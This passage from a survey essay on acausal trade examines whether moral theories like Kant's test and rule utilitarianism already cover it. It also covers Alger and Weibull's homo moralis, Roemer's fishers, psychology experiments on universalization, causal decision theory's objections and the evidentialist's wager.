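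Each step is open to doubt. Many animals do well with simple habits that suit their surroundings, and successful aliens might do the same without reasoning about distant minds. Even careful reasoners may think too differently to predict one another accurately. An advanced civilisation might hide from others, or leave them alone because it values their diversity. If most civilisations were like this, a host made up of the few that wanted influence would have a weak claim to represent the rest.

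A norm also differs from an order in that it lasts because many parties follow it and expect the others to. If one member of the host were strong enough to impose a rule with almost no effort, we might still have a very good prudential reason to obey, but the rule would no longer reflect a shared practice. The constitutive and derivative grounds would both be much weaker.

In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom argues that cosmic cooperation deserves some investment even if it has only a small chance of working. One good reason to rescue a bumble bee that has flown into the house, he writes, is "to play C with the great unknown", where C stands for "cooperate". Opening a window takes so little effort that a small chance of success may well justify it. The argument is weaker when the sacrifice is large, because then it matters much more whether the host exists and what it wants. Someone who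 already thinks that bees matter has a reason to open the window even if there is no host.

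## The view that ordinary moral reasoning already covers it

On the view that ordinary moral reasoning already covers acausal trade, moral philosophers have long recommended the same actions as Hofstadter and Oesterheld, and the newer theory adds only an unfamiliar reason for them. People who have never heard of decision theory ask "What if everyone did that?" about litter, taxes and voting, and the same question leads them to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

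### The golden rule, Kant's test and rule utilitarianism

The golden rule implies that each prisoner in the prisoner's dilemma should cooperate, since each would like the other to. But applying the rule means imagining oneself in someone else's place, so it gives little guidance when an act makes no difference to anyone in particular. For example, a voter who stays at home harms no particular person whose place she could imagine taking.

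Under Kant's universal law test, a person should act only on a maxim, or policy, that she could at the same time will everyone to follow. In one of Kant's examples, a man borrows money by making a promise he knows he can't keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and he couldn't borrow the money. In another example, a man never helps anyone. A world in which everyone followed his policy could exist, but Kant thinks the man can't will it, because he will sometimes need help himself.

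Schopenhauer complained that this last example rests on egoism, and it does sound like a bargain for mutual aid. Kant's defenders answer that the man's own needs only show which policies he could consistently will. Once the test has ruled his policy out, he has a duty to help even people who can never help him.

Rule utilitarians say an act is right if it follows the rules that would do the most good if generally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes an early version from George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that such rules aim at the good of mankind, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

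The version closest to acausal trade is in Harsanyi's *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory* (1977). He describes act utilitarians and rule utilitarians as both trying to maximise social utility, which he defines by people's preferences. An act utilitarian takes other utilitarians' choices as given, but a rule utilitarian assumes that all utilitarians will use the same strategy, so she is in effect choosing theirs when she chooses her own.

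Suppose a town of 1,000 utilitarians is voting on a clean water supply worth 10,000 units of welfare. The proposal needs 600 votes, and each trip to the polls reduces welfare by one unit. An act utilitarian who expects nobody else to vote stays home, because her vote would achieve nothing. She also stays home if she expects everybody else to vote, because the other 999 votes are enough. The town could end up without clean water even though each person chose correctly given what the others did.

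Rule utilitarians compare strategies for the whole town. If everyone votes, the town gains 9,000 units. It does slightly better if each person votes with 65% probability, perhaps by drawing a numbered ball. About 650 people then turn out, the proposal almost always passes, and the expected gain is about 9,350.

The difference between the two kinds of utilitarian is the same as the difference between a causal reasoner and a superrational one.

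| What she wants | She takes others' choices as given | She expects like-minded people to choose as she does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her own goals | Causal reasoner | Superrational reasoner |
| Everyone's welfare | Act utilitarian | Rule utilitarian |

Moving from the first row to the second means changing one's values, while moving from the first column to the second means changing one's theory of choice. Harsanyi's rule utilitarian has done both. He described her six years before Hofstadter coined the word "superrationality", which supports the claim that moral philosophy had the idea first.

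Those who think ordinary moral reasoning doesn't cover acausal trade can reply that a rule utilitarian needs some reason to assume that others will choose as she does. If her reason is that they think alike, her theory relies on the same correlations as acausal trade, and so depends on decision theory. Harsanyi might not have objected, since he thought that the moral rules of utilitarianism had a logical status similar to that of theorems in decision theory. A Kantian doesn't need these correlations, because she asks what would happen if everyone followed her policy and doesn't claim that anyone will.

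The moral theories also differ in how much trade they cover. Since Harsanyi counts preferences, he might tell us to make green triangles for distant agents if enough of them wanted triangles badly enough. Elsewhere he excluded malicious preferences, so he wouldn't help Oesterheld's sadists. Kant's test doesn't require anyone to make triangles.

### One formula with two readings

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull have given universalization a mathematical form. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe a person who maximises

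(1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x),

where x is her act, y is the other person's act, and π(x, y) is the material payoff to someone who does x when the other does y. The first part is what she actually gets. The second is what she would get if both of them did x. The number k, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the second part. If k is 0 she is *homo oeconomicus*, who cares only about her own payoff, and if k is 1 she is *homo kantiensis*, who does whatever would be best if everybody did it. Anyone on this scale is *homo moralis*.

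With Drescher's payoffs of $99, $100, $1 and $0, defecting earns her one dollar more whatever the other player does, which adds 1 − k to the total. If both players cooperated she would get $99, and if both defected she would get $1, so cooperating adds 98k. She therefore cooperates when

98k > 1 − k, that is, when k > 1/99.

An evidential reasoner cooperates at the same threshold if k is her decision correlation, because her expected payoff follows the same formula. Suppose a selfish player thinks there is a probability k that the other player will do whatever she does, and that otherwise his choice, y, has nothing to do with hers. Her expected payoff from doing x is k times π(x, x) plus (1 − k) times π(x, y), which is the formula for *homo moralis*. For *homo moralis*, k is instead how much the player cares about what would happen if both players did the same.

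So if neither player knows the other's choice, the two readings give the same verdict in every game of this kind, as long as the players choose between definite acts. If they can randomise, the verdicts can differ. In Alger and Weibull's example of a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 7 for a lone defector, 5 each for mutual cooperation, 3 each for mutual defection and 2 for a lone cooperator. With k at one half, *homo moralis* cooperates two times in three. A selfish player will do the same if she thinks there is an even chance that the other player follows her policy but randomises independently. If she thinks there is an even chance that he will do exactly what she does, even when she randomises, she can do no better than to cooperate every time.

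The difference is larger if she learns that the other player has defected. Cooperating still costs her a dollar, as it did before she knew, and the second part of the formula doesn't depend on what he did. So with Drescher's payoffs and k above 1/99, *homo moralis* still cooperates and leaves with nothing. An evidential reasoner defects, because her choice is no longer evidence about his.

The formula also doesn't settle why a player should cooperate when the verdicts agree. Suppose one player cooperates because she wouldn't want everyone to defect, and another cooperates because doing so makes it more likely that she will be paid. If each learned that her counterpart had chosen by tossing a coin, only the second would change her mind.

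### Where k comes from

Alger and Weibull ask whether people would turn out like this, rather than simply assuming it. They consider which preferences would survive if people with higher material payoffs had more descendants or imitators, and if nobody could see anyone else's preferences. *Homo moralis* doesn't need other people to recognise it, unlike Gauthier's constrained maximisers.

The answer depends on who meets whom. People often deal with relatives, neighbours or members of the same religion, so they meet people who share their values more often than they would by chance. Alger and Weibull measure this with an index of assortativity, s. In a population of cooperators with a few defectors, s is the chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the chance that a defector meets one. This is the difference p − q from the prisoner's dilemma, measured across a population instead of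 estimated by a player.

Now suppose that nearly everybody does x and that a few newcomers do z. With probability s, a newcomer meets another newcomer, and otherwise she meets one of the majority. On average she gets

(1 − s) × π(z, x) + s × π(z, z),

which is the formula again, with s in place of k. If the majority already have a weight of k = s, then x is the act that makes this quantity as large as possible, and no newcomer can do better by acting differently. With Drescher's payoffs, a few cooperators among defectors average 99s dollars while the defectors get $1. So the cooperators will spread when s is above 1/99.

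If each child copies the values of one parent at random, two siblings will have copied the same parent half the time, so s is one half. Evolution would then favour people who, when dealing with their siblings, gave equal weight to their own payoff and to what would happen if both did the same. Among people who meet at random, s is 0 and *homo oeconomicus* survives.

Alger and Weibull say that *Homo moralis* also behaves much as people do in experiments. For example, she gives money away when she could keep it all, and contributes more to public goods than a selfish person would. This is weak support for their theory, because an ordinary altruist, who gives some weight to the other person's payoff, would do these things too.

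An altruist and *Homo moralis* can behave very differently. Suppose two drivers would each get 2 if both kept left, 1 if both kept right, and 0 if they collided. One knows that the other keeps right. An altruist keeps right too. *Homo moralis* with k above one half keeps left, because it would be better if everyone kept left, and causes a collision.

*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's main result and a way to repair it. It also argues that the result fails if players can randomise or settle into different roles. When players can randomise, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. Evolution may therefore have led people to care about each other rather than to universalise.

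If the original result is right, a defender of acausal trade could say that conscience is a rough estimate of how closely our choices are correlated with those of the people we usually meet. But the reason a motive evolved needn't be what the person wants. People like sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, yet a child who asks for a sweet isn't asking for calories. If *homo moralis* moves to a city where she meets only strangers unlike herself, she and her descendants keep cooperating, at least until evolution changes their motives, whereas an evidential reasoner stops as soon as she notices that the strangers are unlike her.

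### Roemer's fishers

The economist John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, which he introduced in 2010, builds universalization into how people make decisions rather than into their preferences, which can be entirely selfish. A player in ordinary game theory considers whether she would gain by changing what she does while everyone else carries on as before, whereas a player in Roemer's model considers whether she would gain if everyone changed what they do in the same proportion. An outcome is a Kantian equilibrium if no player would gain from any such change.

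Suppose two people fish in the same lake, and a day's fishing yields 12 kilos minus one kilo for every day the two fish in total that month. If each fishes for four days, a day yields 4 kilos and each takes home 16. Neither can do better alone, since fishing three or five days would bring in only 15. But if each fished for three days, a day would yield 6 kilos and each would take home 18. Each would then be tempted to fish a fourth day, which would raise her catch to 20 if the other stayed at three. Roemer's fisher asks instead what would happen if both fished a third more, sees that each would be back at 16, and stays at three days.

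*Homo kantiensis* also fishes for three days, and *homo moralis* fishes for 12/(3 + k) days, which is between three and four. Roemer's method also works for people in different positions. If one fisher goes out for four days and the other for two, they catch 24 and 12 kilos, and neither would want both of them to fish proportionally more or less. So the method prevents overfishing in this lake but doesn't determine how to share the catch, which the fishers might consider the main moral question.

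Roemer's players want what selfish people want and differ only in how they choose, so they belong in the same part of the table as Hofstadter's superrational players. But Roemer explains their choices by trust and solidarity, and doesn't claim that one fisher's restraint is evidence of the other's. It is hard to say whether the players have a moral motive or an unusual method of pursuing their own interests, and the mathematics is the same either way.

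### Voters and cold water

Experiments might show why people cooperate if the formulas can't. *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) tested whether people choose acts that are signs of something good even when the acts don't cause it. In the first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. The researchers told some of them that people who live long can bear the cold for longer after exercise, and told others the reverse. On the second trial, the students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told went with a long life.

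Quattrone and Tversky's cold-water experiment resembles the smoking lesion. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of student notes on the paper, the experimenters presented the difference as one between two types of heart, and nobody can change her type of heart by keeping her arm in cold water. The students were acting on diagnostic value, though perhaps without admitting it to themselves, and not for moral reasons, since nobody else would benefit. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) used four experiments with a dot-tracking task to study when this happens. They argue that it depends on circumstances vague enough for people to treat their actions as something they merely observe about themselves. An evidential reasoner of the kind philosophers discuss doesn't need this vagueness, because she openly chooses the act for what it indicates.

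In their second experiment, which was about voting, Quattrone and Tversky gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about who decides elections. According to Wikisum, the imaginary country in the experiment had two parties with 4 million supporters each, and 4 million independents. On one theory, the parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates and the independents would decide the result. On the other, the independents would split evenly, and the party that got more of its supporters to the polls would win. A single vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but more students said they would vote under the second.

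Evidential reasoning explains this well. Under the second theory, a supporter who votes has some evidence that people like her are voting, which is good news for her party. But a student who asked "What if everyone like me stayed at home?" would also see more reason to vote under the second theory, because the party would lose only under that theory. Some students may also have made a causal mistake. According to Wikisum, those who read the second theory were more likely to think that their decision would affect other supporters. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it relied on what students said they would do in an imaginary election.

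### Prisoners who don't know

*Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992) reports one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in which players sometimes learned the other player's choice before making their own. About 3% cooperated after learning that the other player had defected, 16% after learning that the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. Many people therefore defected after learning either choice but cooperated when they didn't know.

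This violates the sure-thing principle, which says that someone who would prefer an option whichever way a question turned out should also prefer it before knowing the answer. An evidential reasoner would produce exactly this pattern and wouldn't think it a mistake, because her choice is evidence about the other player's only until she learns what he did. *Homo moralis* wouldn't produce it, because in a game where defecting always gains the same amount, she makes the same choice in all three conditions. Someone who believed in returning favours would have cooperated at least as often after learning that the other player had cooperated as when she didn't know his choice.

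Shafir and Tversky nevertheless explain the pattern as a failure to think through each possibility. In a companion paper, *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, they suggest that people may have one good reason for choosing an option if an event occurs and a different reason if it doesn't. A player defects to protect herself if she knows the other has defected, and to make more money if she knows the other has cooperated. If she doesn't know, she has neither reason clearly in mind, so she may cooperate. On this account, she isn't reasoning morally or evidentially.

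Of all the results in the experiments, these players' choices look most like evidential reasoning, but choices alone don't show what people were thinking. The players who cooperated without knowing their opponents' choices might have expected their opponents to match them, or they might have hoped for the best outcome for both without working out what each act would bring.

### Fishing with a better hook

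Moral judgments are a better test, because an experimenter can remove the evidential reason and see whether people still universalize. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) did this in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, using what they call threshold problems, in which an act is harmless if a few people do it but harms everybody if many do.

In their main story, 20 people on holiday fish in a lake, and a new hook lets each of them catch far more. If fewer than three use it, nothing bad happens. If more than seven use it, the fish will all be gone by the end of the summer. John would like to use the hook, and he has learned by asking that nobody else will. In one version, the others aren't interested in catching more fish. In the other, they would all like to but have decided not to because they are worried about the fish.

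John can safely use the hook in either version, yet 76% of participants thought it acceptable when the others weren't interested and only 44% when they were. This result is based on about 600 people, after the researchers excluded almost 400 others for failing control questions. A further study of 250 people used a scenario in which everyone else was interested but committed to traditional fishing. In that study, 93% accepted John's use of the hook if no amount of fishing could harm the fish, and 51% if fishing above a threshold could.

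Participants seemed to be asking what would happen if everyone felt free to use the hook. Levine and colleagues distinguish this from asking what would happen if everyone used it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but that doesn't make it wrong to become one, because everyone already feels free to do so and most people don't want to.

Evidential reasoning doesn't explain these judgments. John already knows that nobody else on the lake will use the hook, so his choice isn't evidence about theirs, and the researchers excluded participants who didn't accept this. An updateless reasoner could still agree with the majority, since a policy of using the hook whenever everyone else refrains would be disastrous if all 20 followed it. The study provides no evidence that participants thought about policies this way, but it doesn't rule it out.

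Another study tested whose welfare people had in mind. John runs a tour boat, and a new motor oil would increase his profits and the fishermen's. If too many people used the oil, the fish would die, but the tours would continue. 71% of participants thought it was acceptable for John to use the oil when the others weren't interested in it, but only 42% did when they were. Most people in a separate group recognised that John would be no worse off if everyone used the oil. This counts against a trading explanation, because a selfish John would have nothing to fear from others who chose as he did. It also counts against one reading of Kant's test, on which a policy fails only if it would defeat its own purpose when everyone followed it. The judgments fit better with rule utilitarianism, or with the view that moral rules are those everyone could agree to.

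Not everyone universalizes, even in these cases. When the researchers varied the number of people who would like to use the hook from 0 to 19, 55% of participants always accepted John's use of it and 18% never did. Only the remaining 27% changed their answers, mostly once that number became large enough to do harm. Half of the original 700 participants failed the control questions, so the true share in the population might be quite different.

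Levine and colleagues replicated an earlier study, in which 77% of responses to threshold problems accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a good explanation of why an act was wrong. They also found traces of the same reasoning in 191 children aged 4 to 11. In one story, a boy wanted to take a stone from a path for his collection, and children were less likely to accept his taking it if all the other children in the story collected stones too. The effect was small, and about 79% of the children who heard one version with interested friends and another without gave the same answer to both.

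Later work examines how people manage to universalize. *How do People Universalize?* uses the example of someone who jumps a queue. To fully imagine a world without queues, an observer would have to work out how each person would push in while expecting everyone else to do the same. The paper compares people's judgments with models of the simpler methods they might use.

The two experiments show different kinds of reasoning. In the cold-water experiment, people act on what their behaviour indicates, with no moral question involved. In the hook experiment, some people universalize when they know that their behaviour indicates nothing about anyone else's. A person could easily reason in both ways without reducing either to the other.

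### Who is "everyone"?

Someone who universalizes has to decide how to describe her action. Levine and colleagues point out that if John uses the hook on 17 July, the rule might be that everybody may use it, that everybody named John may use it, or that everybody may use it on 17 July. A careful cheat can usually find a description that fits only himself. Kant's followers answer that the test applies to the policy a person is really acting on, and John's name has nothing to do with why he wants more fish. That answer helps with the silly cases but leaves others open to argument.

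Acausal reasoning gives a different answer, because the relevant group is everyone whose choices are correlated with the agent's. She can't shrink that group by redescribing her act, for the reason Oesterheld gives against looking for rules that exclude others. Ordinary morality doesn't already supply this constraint, so the claim that acausal trade adds nothing looks too strong.

But it would be a strange way to fix a moral theory. If John's choice were correlated with those of only two other fishermen, his group of three could be too small to destroy the fish, so the theory could allow him to use the hook even though 19 others had given it up. Most people who object to his using it would say that he was taking advantage of all 19. They wouldn't withdraw the objection on learning that 17 of the others make decisions differently from him.

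### Eggs, vending machines and forests

Some people who write about acausal trade think it is much more common than discussions of distant civilisations suggest, because ordinary trade already has an acausal element. The owner of a vending machine installs it because she predicts that people will put coins in, and people put coins in because they predict that a drink will come out. Each acts on a guess about the other, often without meeting. Rough guesses about how people behave are enough for this, without a simulation or a proof.

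This is true of vending machines, but a causal reasoner has no trouble with them. She puts in a coin because that causes a drink to come out. The owner stocks the machine because it has brought in coins before, and because customers would complain if it took their money and gave them nothing. The claim is more interesting when nothing enforces the exchange.

A farmer leaves boxes of eggs by the road with a tin for the money. Each box costs her £2 and sells for £3, so the stall is worth keeping if more than two thirds of the people who take eggs pay for them. A walker who will never come back finds the last box, with nobody in sight. The eggs are already there, just as the million is already in Drescher's transparent box, so a selfish walker who isn't updateless takes them without paying. An updateless walker may pay, because farmers don't leave eggs out for people whose policy is to steal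 them.

Most walkers who pay do so for a simpler reason: the eggs belong to the farmer. They would pay even if she had left the eggs there by mistake and had predicted nothing. The mistake would matter to an updateless walker, because her policy would have played no part in putting the eggs by the road. Ordinary honesty therefore gives walkers a reason to pay whenever the acausal reason does here, and also when the eggs were left by mistake.

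Dealings between generations are a harder case for causal reasoning, because the dead can't receive anything and people who don't yet exist can't give anything. Suppose each generation inherits a forest of oaks, gains 10 units by felling them, and can give up 2 units to plant new ones that it won't live to see. Selfish causal reasoners fell the trees and plant nothing, and so do selfish evidential reasoners who update. But if every generation planted, each after the first would gain 8 units, while if none did, only the generation that inherited the original forest would gain anything. A selfish updateless reasoner might therefore plant, if she thinks earlier generations reasoned as she does.

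People have planted trees for their descendants without any theory of acausal trade, and they would usually explain it by gratitude, fairness or concern for whoever comes next. These reasons don't depend on how earlier generations decided what to do. If the forest had grown wild, the first generation to fell it would have had no planters to thank, and no earlier decision to plant trees for it that its own choice could be correlated with. It would still have had a reason to plant, because its grandchildren would have needed wood.

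## The view that no trade takes place

A causal decision theorist can agree that distant civilisations exist, that some of them reason as she does, and that her choice is good evidence of theirs. She denies that any of this gives her a reason to help them. Lewis likewise thought it rational to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, even if the two prisoners are certain that they will decide alike.

### What helping can cause

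James Joyce, one of the theory's main defenders, sets out the calculation in his talk *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009). An agent lists "dependency hypotheses", each of which fully describes how the things she cares about might depend on what she does. The value of an act A is then

U(A) = the sum, over all hypotheses K, of P(K) × u(A, K),

where P(K) is the probability she gives to K, and u(A, K) is how good things would be if she did A and K were true.

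In the exchange where each civilisation can make 10 units of its own good or 30 of the other's, Ada considers three hypotheses: Bo will help whatever she does, he won't help whatever she does, or he will help only if she does. Let a be the probability that he helps regardless and d the probability that his help depends on hers. Helping is worth 30(a + d) and not helping is worth 30a + 10, so she should help if d is more than 1/3. An evidential reasoner uses the same threshold for the correlation between her decision and Bo's. But d is the probability that Ada's act determines whether Bo helps, which is zero for civilisations that can never affect each other. Not helping is therefore worth 10 units more than helping.

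Ada may still learn something about Bo from her own inclinations. Suppose she thinks Bo is 20% likely to help when she is inclined to refuse, and 80% likely when she is inclined to help. Helping is then worth 6 units and refusing 16 when she is inclined to refuse, and helping is worth 24 and refusing 34 when she is inclined to help. An evidential reasoner compares 24 with 16 and helps. A causal reasoner compares the two acts at the same probability, 24 with 34 or 6 with 16, and refuses either way. On Joyce's account, information about what one is likely to do matters only if it bears on what the available acts would cause. In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Dorst follows Joyce in distinguishing how auspicious an act is from how efficacious it is.

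The philosopher John Leslie (1991) thinks this distinction matters less than it seems. He imagines an exact double in the other half of the universe, who throws a stone whenever Leslie does. If Leslie wants a bird killed over there, he only has to throw a stone here. He calls this "quasi-causing" the bird's death, and considers it as good as causation for getting things done.

Whether Leslie is right depends on how to read "if I threw a stone, my double would throw one". Someone who sees a high barometer reading may reasonably say that if it had read low, a storm would have been coming, because something would have caused the low reading. But pushing the needle down wouldn't bring on a storm. Philosophers call reasoning from an event back to its cause "back-tracking". Lewis (1981), in *'Why Ain'cha Rich?'*, says he is persuaded only by ordinary conditionals, which don't back-track. On the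 ordinary reading, Leslie's double would have done the same whether or not Leslie threw his stone.

### If causal reasoners are so clever, why are they poorer?

With the same probabilities, civilisations like Ada's that help end up richer on average than those that refuse. Likewise, people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer on average than those who take both. Lewis replies that "the riches were reserved for the irrational", and that causal reasoners never had a choice about the million because there was no million to be had when they chose.

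Joyce has a character called Rachel give the reply, in a passage from his 1999 book that Yudkowsky quotes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. Rachel takes the thousand dollars, while Irene refuses it and gets the million. Rachel admits that she would like to be the sort of person who refuses, since the predictor would then have made her rich. But she is wishing for Irene's opportunities, and she still thinks that anyone should take the thousand, whichever sort of person they are. A causal reasoner can similarly wish she belonged to a civilisation whose distant counterparts were generous, and still keep her 10 units.

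Yudkowsky objects that the predictor rewards people only for what they choose, not for how they reason. Rachel could have chosen as Irene did, so his advice to her is to "just do the act you envy". Chappell, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, answers that Rachel doesn't envy the act, because she would most like to have Irene's disposition when the predictor looks at her and then take both boxes.

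Chappell adapts an example that the philosopher Derek Parfit used against Gauthier. Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, so his neighbour Tom, who always carries out his threats, stops making them. One day Tom makes a threat by mistake. Joe ignores it, and Tom blows them both up. Being disposed to ignore threats was good for Joe, even though acting on that disposition that day was a disaster.

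The dispute is partly about whose riches to compare. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a dinner at which known causal decision theorists choose from a five-star menu, while evidential ones choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but that doesn't support their theory, because the guests had different options. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a one-boxer press a two-boxer to explain which comparisons would be fair. Among people whose partners have already made the same choice, those who refuse to help are always 10 units richer, but among everyone who faces the choice, those who help are richer.

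Lewis asks whether a predictor could reverse Newcomb's problem by rewarding whichever choice is irrational by evidential standards. The predictor couldn't, because announcing a large enough reward would make that choice good news, and therefore rational by those standards. So evidential reasoners can't be put in the position of causal reasoners in Newcomb's problem, who can foresee that the choice they consider irrational will be the one rewarded. Lewis concludes that the debate is a standoff, in which each side can consistently go on believing what it did before.

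### Only moral reasons are left

If the causal theory is right, Ada can still have a reason to help Bo, but it can't be that his civilisation will help hers. She might care about what he wants. If a unit of Bo's good matters to her more than a third as much as a unit of her own, she should help, because she can produce three times as much of his good as of her own. She might instead think she has a duty to help strangers, whether or not she cares about them. A paperclip maximiser has neither reason, and no fact about distant civilisations could give it one. On this view, only ethics can give an agent a reason to help others beyond its reach for their sake.

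Many moral views wouldn't provide such a reason either. Ada can't make Bo happier or healthier, or let him know that she has done what he wanted. If morality is only about how people's lives feel, his wish for more art in her part of the universe matters only if someone there enjoys the art. She can owe the art to Bo only if she thinks it's good to satisfy people's wishes even when they never find out, as many of us think about the wishes of the dead.

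If no trade takes place, the strange bargains disappear along with the useful ones. Ada needn't make green triangles to get something in return, and if she makes them out of respect for distant wishes, she can decide how much weight to give those wishes. But we also lose the hope of giving an egoist a reason to treat distant strangers well.

### Trades that are causal after all

Some cases that people call acausal trade involve ordinary causation. A woman's will might set up a fund that pays $50 to charity whenever someone plants a rose on her grave. A gardener plants one without ever having met her, and her executor sees it and pays. The gardener and the woman can't communicate, but planting the rose causes the payment.

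A commitment made early enough can also work causally. As Yudkowsky notes, even causal decision theorists agree that someone who can bind herself to take one box before the predictor examines her should do so, because that causes the predictor to fill the box. Two colonies could exchange binding promises before drifting out of contact. A selfish causal reasoner would break a non-binding promise as soon as the other colony was out of reach. Civilisations that have never been in contact can't exchange binding promises.

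Simulation is a harder case. Suppose Bo decides whether to help by running a simulation of Ada so detailed that it has experiences just like hers. Ada knows this, so she can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, deciding to help causes Bo to send the original Ada's civilisation 30 units of its good. If she is the original, helping costs that civilisation 10 units. Let h be the probability that she is the simulation. Helping then has the better causal effects when

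30h > 10(1 − h), that is, when h > 1/4.

If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, helping is worth 10 units more on average than refusing. Neal uses the same reasoning to make an exception for Newcomb's problem when the predictor simulates the chooser. The stakes there are so unequal that the chooser should take one box if there is more than about a one in a thousand chance that she is the simulation.

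This works only if the simulated Ada cares about the original's civilisation. If she cares only about her own future, and Bo will switch her off when she has decided, she has nothing to gain. Ada must also be able to believe that she could be whatever Bo uses to predict her. Lewis counts beads on an abacus and marks on paper as possible replicas, but Ada may reasonably doubt that she is either. If Bo relies on a short proof about her instead, as Critch recommends, there may be no simulated Ada.

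### Partners who are too different or too little known

One can accept evidential decision theory and still doubt that distant agents are similar enough to trade with. Lewis points out that if the other prisoner is too unreliable a replica, every theory of choice recommends defecting, so his prisoners' dilemma poses no puzzle. For evidential decision theory to recommend cooperating in that game, the other prisoner has to match one's choice only slightly more than half the time, the rate at which two coin tosses match. Bo can give Ada only three times what she gives up, so the theory recommends helping him only if he matches her choice more than two thirds of the time.

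Oesterheld's appeal to vast numbers of agents helps only if agents who want different things from Ada are common enough, and think enough like her, to outweigh what agents who want what she wants would give up. Nobody has measured how common such agents are or how similar their thinking is to hers.

Another problem for trade by prediction is that Bo may know too little about Ada. Suppose he knows only that 70% of civilisations like hers help. He will predict a 70% chance of help from Ada whether or not she is going to help, so his prediction gives her no reason to help. For her choice to matter, he needs a model good enough to tell an Ada who helps from one who doesn't. But he has never observed her, and has to work out that she exists from general facts about the universe.

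He and Ada would also have to pick each other out from an enormous number of possible civilisations. For every civilisation that wants green triangles, there might be another that hates them. If Ada can't tell which kind is more common, she can't expect to gain by making any. The same objection applies to Pascal's argument for believing in God, since a different god might punish the belief that the first would reward.

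This doubt is strongest against trades in which two particular civilisations each predict the other. It is weaker against Critch's most general norms, such as leaving strangers alone, and against evidential cooperation, which doesn't require a detailed model of anyone.

### Is it trade or coordination?

Another doubt concerns the word "trade". When two people trade, each gives something up because the other will then give something back. In Oesterheld's circle and line of players, nobody repays the person who helped her. "Coordination" may be a more accurate word, since each player does her part under a policy they all follow.

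A woman who writes a shopping list in the morning and buys what is on it in the evening is carrying out one plan at two different times, not trading with her earlier self. Similarly, an updateless reasoner follows one plan across the different situations she might find herself in, and several people can do the same if they all follow one procedure. They might adopt it without knowing exactly what it will require, as people do when they join an organisation. The procedure might then serve aims that none of them had at the start.

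This description changes the moral question. In a trade, we ask whether the terms are fair and whether each side got what it was owed. Under a shared policy there may be no debts, and we ask instead whether the policy is good and who had a say in it. Harsanyi's rule utilitarians coordinate through a shared policy, since none of them gives another anything in return for voting.

But agents who are said to be coordinating may have conflicting interests. Two ambulance crews who lose radio contact may both follow a manual that sends one north and the other south. If the first crew goes north, the second does best to go south, so even a causal reasoner follows the manual. If Ada and Bo have a policy of helping each other, each would have 10 units more by abandoning it, whatever the other did. A causal reasoner will therefore abandon it. Calling the policy coordination gives her no reason to keep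 it, and doesn't explain how agents who have never thought about one another come to share a policy.

### A wager for people who aren't sure

Few people can be certain which decision theory is right, and this uncertainty might be a reason to cooperate. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist should usually act as evidential decision theory recommends, even if they think causal decision theory is much more likely to be true.

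Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine in the boxes. The first box holds a dose that will save one life. The second holds ten such doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and none otherwise. By causal standards, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only the second. By evidential standards, taking only the second saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8 lives.

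Now suppose she gives evidential decision theory a probability of 1% and weights the stakes under each theory by the probability she gives it. The weighted stakes are 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives in favor of taking one box and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives in favor of taking both, so she takes both.

In a large universe, however, many others may face similar choices. If her taking one box is evidence that another person is one percentage point more likely to do the same, that is worth a further 0.088 lives by evidential standards but nothing by causal standards, because she has no effect on the other person. The comparison depends on how many such people there are.

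| Others whose choices are correlated with hers | Lives at stake by evidential standards | The same, weighted at 1% | Lives at stake by causal standards, weighted at 99% | What she should take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.8 | 0.088 | 0.99 | Both boxes |
| 100 | 17.6 | 0.176 | 0.99 | Both boxes |
| 1,025 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Either |
| 10,000 | 888.8 | 8.888 | 0.99 | One box |

MacAskill and colleagues think the true number is probably well above 1,025. They cite an estimate by Bostrom that Earth alone could sustain 10 million billion future lives of normal length. They also say the argument works for functional decision theory, because that theory too takes account of some correlations without causation.

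The agent has to care about what happens far away, but not for moral reasons. A paperclip maximiser could make the same calculation.

Ada must also subtract what she loses when civilisations of her own kind help. Suppose her helping makes each civilisation in some large group one percentage point more likely to help. On average, each civilisation of Bo's kind then produces 0.3 more units of her good, and each of her own kind produces 0.1 fewer. If she gives evidential decision theory a probability of 1%, and there are equal numbers of both kinds, she should help when there are more than 5,000 of each. If her own kind is more than three times as common as Bo's, no number is large enough, because even an evidential reasoner would then refuse.

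### Why hedge?

The argument only works if the agent hedges between decision theories instead of following the one she finds most plausible. MacAskill and colleagues support hedging with two altered versions of Newcomb's problem. In the first, the sure prize is a stick of gum, and the predictor puts a million doses of a cure in the opaque box for those who leave the gum. Most people would leave it, since a causal reasoner who is wrong could lose a million lives to gain some gum. In the second, the sure prize is a million doses, and those who leave it get another million doses and the gum. Here it seems better to take both boxes. In a study by some of the same researchers and others, people took only the opaque box more often when more was at stake according to evidential decision theory.

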